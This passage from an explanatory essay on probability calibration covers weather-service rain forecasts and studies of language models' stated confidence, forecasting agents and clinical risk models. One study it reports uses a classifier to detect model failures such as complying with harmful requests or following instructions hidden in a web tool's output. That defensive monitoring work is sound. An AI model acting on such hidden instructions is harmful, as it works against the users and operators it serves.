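The conflict depends on people acting on the forecasts exactly as announced, and some recent methods drop that assumption instead of changing the measure. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a small random number to each forecast before acting on it. If the noise is about as large as the square root of the smooth calibration error, the loss exceeds that of the nearest calibrated forecasts by at most the order of that square root. In the alternating example, the noise is up to about 0.022 in either direction. The person with a cutoff of 0.5 is then wrong on about 52 percent of days instead of all of them, which is almost as good as with a constant forecast of 0.5. But the original forecasts separated wet days from dry ones perfectly, and the method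 can't recover that information.

Bairaktari and colleagues prefer that people round the forecasts. They first prove that a measure can limit the loss relative to all other rules only if people change their behaviour in some way. The forecaster from the previous section knows the true probabilities, which are all different and between 1/3 and 2/3, and announces them. On any finite sample, someone with hindsight could replace each forecast with the actual outcome and reduce the squared error by at least 1/9. A measure that limits every such loss must therefore be at least 1/9 on every sample, however large, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

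Rounding prevents this because many cases then share a forecast. If people act on forecasts rounded down to one of about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values, where T is the number of cases, their loss is at most twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the ECE on a sample is on the order of 1/T^(1/3). With a million cases, there are about 100 values and the ECE is on the order of 0.01. Bairaktari and colleagues improve on this with a measure based on softer rounding. Their measure has a nearly optimal error rate and doesn't jump when a forecast crosses the boundary of a bin. The protection applies only to people who round the forecasts in the prescribed way, so whoever publishes the calibration error also has to publish the rounding rule.

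## What records of weather forecasters and language models show

Weather services are good subjects for testing calibration because they issue thousands of forecasts using only a few probabilities, usually multiples of 10 percent. Anyone with the record can therefore compare each probability with how often the event occurred, without using bins. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew on operational and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. In a 1981 update of their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues called weather forecasters "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically have several years of practice.

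### Small chances of rain

The forecasts that reach the public can be worse. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, recorded 169,163 forecasts for 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006, made up to nine days ahead. The 17,338 same-day forecasts gave an average chance of rain of 23.2 percent, but it rained only 18 percent of the time, so they failed even mean calibration.

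The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 20 percent 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5 percent of those occasions. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. These forecasts account for about four fifths of the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain. The forecasts of 0, 10, 30 and 100 percent also differed from the frequencies by more than chance can explain, while those from 40 to 90 percent did not. People who acted only on forecasts of 40 percent or more could trust nearly all of those forecasts, but people with a cutoff of 20 percent often prepared for rain that didn't come.

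The Weather Channel's definition should have made its forecasts too low rather than too high. Its forecast for the 12-hour day was the highest of the hourly probabilities, and the chance of rain at some time in the day can't be lower than the chance in any one hour. Bickel and Kim suspect that the forecasters' software caused the error. Forecasters adjusted the probability indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then changed the probability to match. The journalist Nate Silver later reported that the company deliberately exaggerated small chances of rain, because viewers treat 5 percent as a promise of dry weather and complain when it rains. This exaggeration became known as *wet bias*.

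The gap between The Weather Channel's forecasts and how often it rained seems to have shrunk since. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers at 734 stations between November 2008 and October 2010. When The Weather Channel forecast a 20 percent chance of rain, it rained 18 percent of the time in the central states and 17 percent in the Southeast. These figures combine forecasts made one to nine days ahead, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier same-day figure.

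By contrast, the National Weather Service's forecasts were too low on average in the same period. They averaged 18.6 percent in the cool half of the year and 17.4 percent in the warm half, but it rained 22 percent of the time in both. At least part of the shortfall arose because its website did not show chances of 0 percent and rarely showed 10 percent, and the researchers counted every blank as 0. These averages test only mean calibration. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts for Oklahoma City from the National Weather Service and the main local media, and found no clear best provider.

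### Language models' confidence in their answers

Studies of language models usually have far fewer cases, and many can test only confidence calibration.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private, four-option multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions required spatial reasoning, a quarter exact calculation, and a quarter recall of specific words from well-known texts. The rest had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times, and the benchmark used the Brier score to grade its stated confidence.

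Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. With 200 questions, the standard error of such a score is probably around 0.01, so the human and the two lowest-scoring models are effectively tied.

The study's baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25 percent every time. Five models did worse. A perfectly calibrated model with little resolution can score as high as 0.25, so doing worse than the baseline doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. Flash-Lite's score is well above 0.25, so its calibration term must be at least 0.117, which means the root-mean-square gap between its confidence and its accuracy was at least 0.34.

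ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compared average confidence with accuracy for each type of question, which tests mean calibration on four subsets. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four. On the unknowable questions, the best models tended to say 25 percent but were right more often than that, presumably because some of the options were more plausible than others. Some models refused to quote from copyrighted books, and the researchers replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25 percent confidence. Part of those models' records therefore comes from the scoring rule.

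Forecasts of future events avoid the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four agents with web access for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss about a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches. They calculated the ECE for the top pick, using ten bins. Their Brier score adds the squared errors on all three outcomes, so a forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.667.

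| Forecaster | Right top picks | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 | 0.116 | 0.4705 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 71 | 0.111 | 0.4729 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 | 0.068 | 0.4828 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 71 | 0.097 | 0.4706 |
| Betting market | 71 | – | 0.4688 |

Gemini had the best ECE and the worst Brier score, which is possible because the ECE covers only the top pick and ignores resolution. Neither ranking is secure. If a perfectly calibrated agent's confidences were spread evenly over five bins, its ECE would average about 0.08 over 104 matches from noise alone. Gemini's 0.068 is below that, and the other three are not far above it. The gap between Gemini's Brier score and the best agent's totals 1.3 over the tournament, and a single match can add as much as 2 to an agent's total.

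All four agents were underconfident, since their top picks won more often than the agents had forecast. The reason may be the tournament rather than the agents, because the betting market looked underconfident too. Teams with about a 62 percent chance in the market won 78 percent of the time. The agents' probabilities for the first-named team also correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's, so whatever calibration the agents had may have come largely from the betting odds.

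A much larger error is visible even in a small sample. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and forecast its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50 percent. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded eight conjectures found to have been settled before the forecasts, and five whose statements were unclear or did not match the original problem. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with proofs or counterexamples formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

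| Stated probability | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts averaged 0.617 and the frequency was 0.103, so mean calibration failed badly. Every band was overconfident, so no errors cancelled, and the ECE of 0.513 is just the difference between the two averages and adds no information. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that would result from forecasting 50 percent for every problem.

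The result counts against the model's calibration even though the model chose the problems itself. Selecting cases by their forecasts is admissible in Dawid's sense, and a fully calibrated forecaster's probabilities would still be accurate for the cases it rated highly. Because of this selection, the study has no evidence about forecasts below 0.5. The forecasts were for one or two focused sessions, but the actual attempts used parallel copies of the model over weeks, which should have made success more likely.

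The model did succeed more often on problems to which it gave higher probabilities. It solved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 0.75 or more, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are useful for ranking problems. Nine successes are limited evidence for this, because 17 problems chosen at random would include at least four of the nine about 7 percent of the time. Some of the solved problems were also linked, so there were fewer than nine independent successes.

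A model trained to forecast can still be overconfident. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied one such model with 8 billion parameters. They generated 29,600 answers by varying the randomness of its output, and it was overconfident throughout. The answers covered only 296 questions, so the effective sample is much smaller than 29,600. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activations predicted whether its answers were right with a much lower ECE than its stated confidence had.

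Forecasts of quantities can have errors that scoring a yes-or-no question does not detect. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models data from the first 12 weeks of 1,339 pre-vaccine measles seasons in American states and asked for five quantiles of later case numbers. More capable models had better continuous ranked probability scores two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead, mainly because they set the 0.9-quantile too high, as if growth in cases would continue. A Brier score for one threshold did not show this reversal. These scores combine calibration and resolution, so the study does not directly test quantile calibration.

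### Errors that disappear in pooled data

Combining many small tests gives a larger sample but can hide errors within each test. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, evaluated Jev, a commercial classifier that answers questions about a text with probabilities. They used it to check the output of five small language models for failures such as complying with a harmful request or following an instruction hidden in a web tool's output. The labels came from existing benchmarks, 31 of which suited a standard yes-or-no question.

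Jev's ECE was only 0.047 when the researchers pooled these benchmarks, but the median was 0.168 when they calculated it separately for each one. Small samples push the ECE upward, so they also calculated the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would have had on the same benchmarks, and the median was 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's ECE was higher than 95 percent of the values that perfect calibration would produce.

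Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 to every text in two benchmarks of equal size, and the failure occurs in 30 percent of the texts in one and 70 percent in the other. The ECE is 0.2 on each benchmark, but it is 0 on the pooled data, where the failure occurs in 50 percent of the texts. The errors cancel as they do within a wide bin. If the bins stay the same, the pooled ECE therefore cannot exceed the average ECE of the benchmarks, weighted by size.

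Jev therefore fails subset calibration, because a single benchmark is a subset that anyone could have picked without looking at its outcomes. Most of the error is in the overall level of Jev's probabilities. Jev usually ranked the texts well, but its average probability on a benchmark differed from the frequency of failures by a median of 0.125. Unreliable labels are not the main cause, since Jev also did worse than the perfectly calibrated classifier on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels. Someone who uses Jev on one kind of failure gets the error of that benchmark, which can't be estimated from the pooled figure.

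The rain forecasts have the same problem. When The Weather Channel gave a 60 percent chance of rain in the central states, rain followed 71 percent of the time six days ahead but only 38 percent of the time eight days ahead, so the overall figure of 44 percent describes neither lead time. Bickel and Kim explained in 2008 that human forecasters rarely intervened beyond six days, so the two lead times represent different forecasting systems that stated the same probabilities.

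### Clinical models compared with known risks

In all of these studies, the only evidence about a probability is whether the event happened. In a simulation, the researcher sets each patient's true risk and can compare the forecast with it directly. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* uses simulation to place models on the medical grades of calibration. It compares three tabular foundation models with five established methods, including a form of logistic regression that remains stable when few patients have the event. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained to read a table of past patients and give a new patient's risk without further fitting.

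The simulation used 200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 past patients, event frequencies of 3, 10 or 30 percent, and four forms of the relationship between predictors and risk. The study applied the tolerances already described, which for weak calibration include a slope within 0.1 of 1. The required sample size for each grade was the smallest number of past patients at which at least 80 percent of the fitted models reached that grade.

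For events with a frequency of 3 or 10 percent, no method reached even weak calibration by this rule with 3,000 patients. At 30 percent, six of the 32 combinations of method and relationship narrowly did so with 3,000. Only one combination, with the foundation model TabPFN-3.5, reached moderate calibration. The next table gives the share of models that were weakly calibrated with 3,000 patients, as a range over the four relationships.

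| Frequency of the event | Stable logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

TabICLv2 did badly largely because its developers divide its scores by a temperature of 0.9, which makes the forecasts more extreme. With a temperature of 1, its share at an event frequency of 10 percent rose to between 62 and 71 percent.

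These sample sizes are larger than the usual guidelines recommend. For the simulated cases, a standard formula gives between 323 and 1,845 patients, but it is designed to produce an average slope of about 0.9. That is the limit of the tolerance for weak calibration, so many models fitted to samples of that size will fall outside that tolerance. The results depend on the choice of tolerances.

The study's criterion for strong calibration limits how far the forecasts can be from a smoothed curve of the true risks. It is therefore a stricter form of moderate calibration, and a model could meet it while giving the wrong risk to patients with particular combinations of predictors.

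Real data in the same study show that calibration can fail in a new population. The models were trained on British stroke patients, 80 percent of whom died or were left dependent, and then tested on patients in other countries, where 55 percent did. The average gap between forecast and frequency was 0.20 to 0.22 for the foundation models and the stable logistic regression. Refitting the intercept and slope on 500 local patients reduced the gap to between 0.014 and 0.023. In the simulation, 100 patients were usually too few for this correction to help. Isotonic regression was the worst correction with either 100 or 500 patients, and its theoretical guarantee becomes useful only with more data.

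### Few forecasters get feedback

The designs differ in which grade they can test, and in whether the forecaster learns the outcomes along the way.

| Record | What it can test | Feedback between forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–2006 | full calibration, at each lead time | yes, with a delay |
| Confidence Bench | confidence calibration, roughly; mean calibration by type of question | no |
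| World Cup | mean calibration of the top pick | yes |
| Open conjectures | mean calibration, for forecasts of at least 0.5 | no |
| Jev | calibration within each benchmark, roughly | no |
| Clinical simulation | mean, weak and moderate calibration | no |

The rain forecasts come closest to the situation in Dawid's theorem. A forecast for nine days ahead doesn't fit it exactly, because the forecaster makes the next eight forecasts before learning the outcome of the first. But if we take only every tenth day, the forecaster knows each outcome before making the next forecast in the series. The theorem applies to each of the ten series, and so to all of them together. Coherent forecasters at The Weather Channel should therefore have been certain that, in the long run, rain would follow a fifth of their 20 percent forecasts. Rain followed so few of them that the published forecasts were poorly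 calibrated, but the theorem concerns what forecasters believe, and the published number was partly the work of a program and perhaps of commercial caution. The forecasters themselves need not have been incoherent or mistaken about the weather.

The World Cup agents also forecast in sequence. After each match, the researchers told them the score and asked them to reflect on their forecast. The agents placed imaginary bets, and each bet is an admissible selection because the agent chose it before the match. Three of the four agents lost 12 to 24 percent of the amount they staked on bets in which they disagreed with the market's favourite. The fourth, Grok, made a profit on such bets but placed only five. This kind of test can expose errors that a calibration curve misses, but one tournament is too short for it. Even for a coherent agent, the gap between the average forecast and the observed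 frequency after 104 matches can have a standard deviation of nearly 0.05.

The model in the study of open conjectures gave all its probabilities before it started work, so it had no feedback. Khaitan and colleagues calculate that nine or fewer successes would have probability about 10⁻²⁴ if the forecasts were right and the outcomes independent. But a coherent forecaster without feedback does not have to treat the outcomes as independent. The record shows that the forecasts were far too high, but not whether the model would have lowered them after its first few failures.
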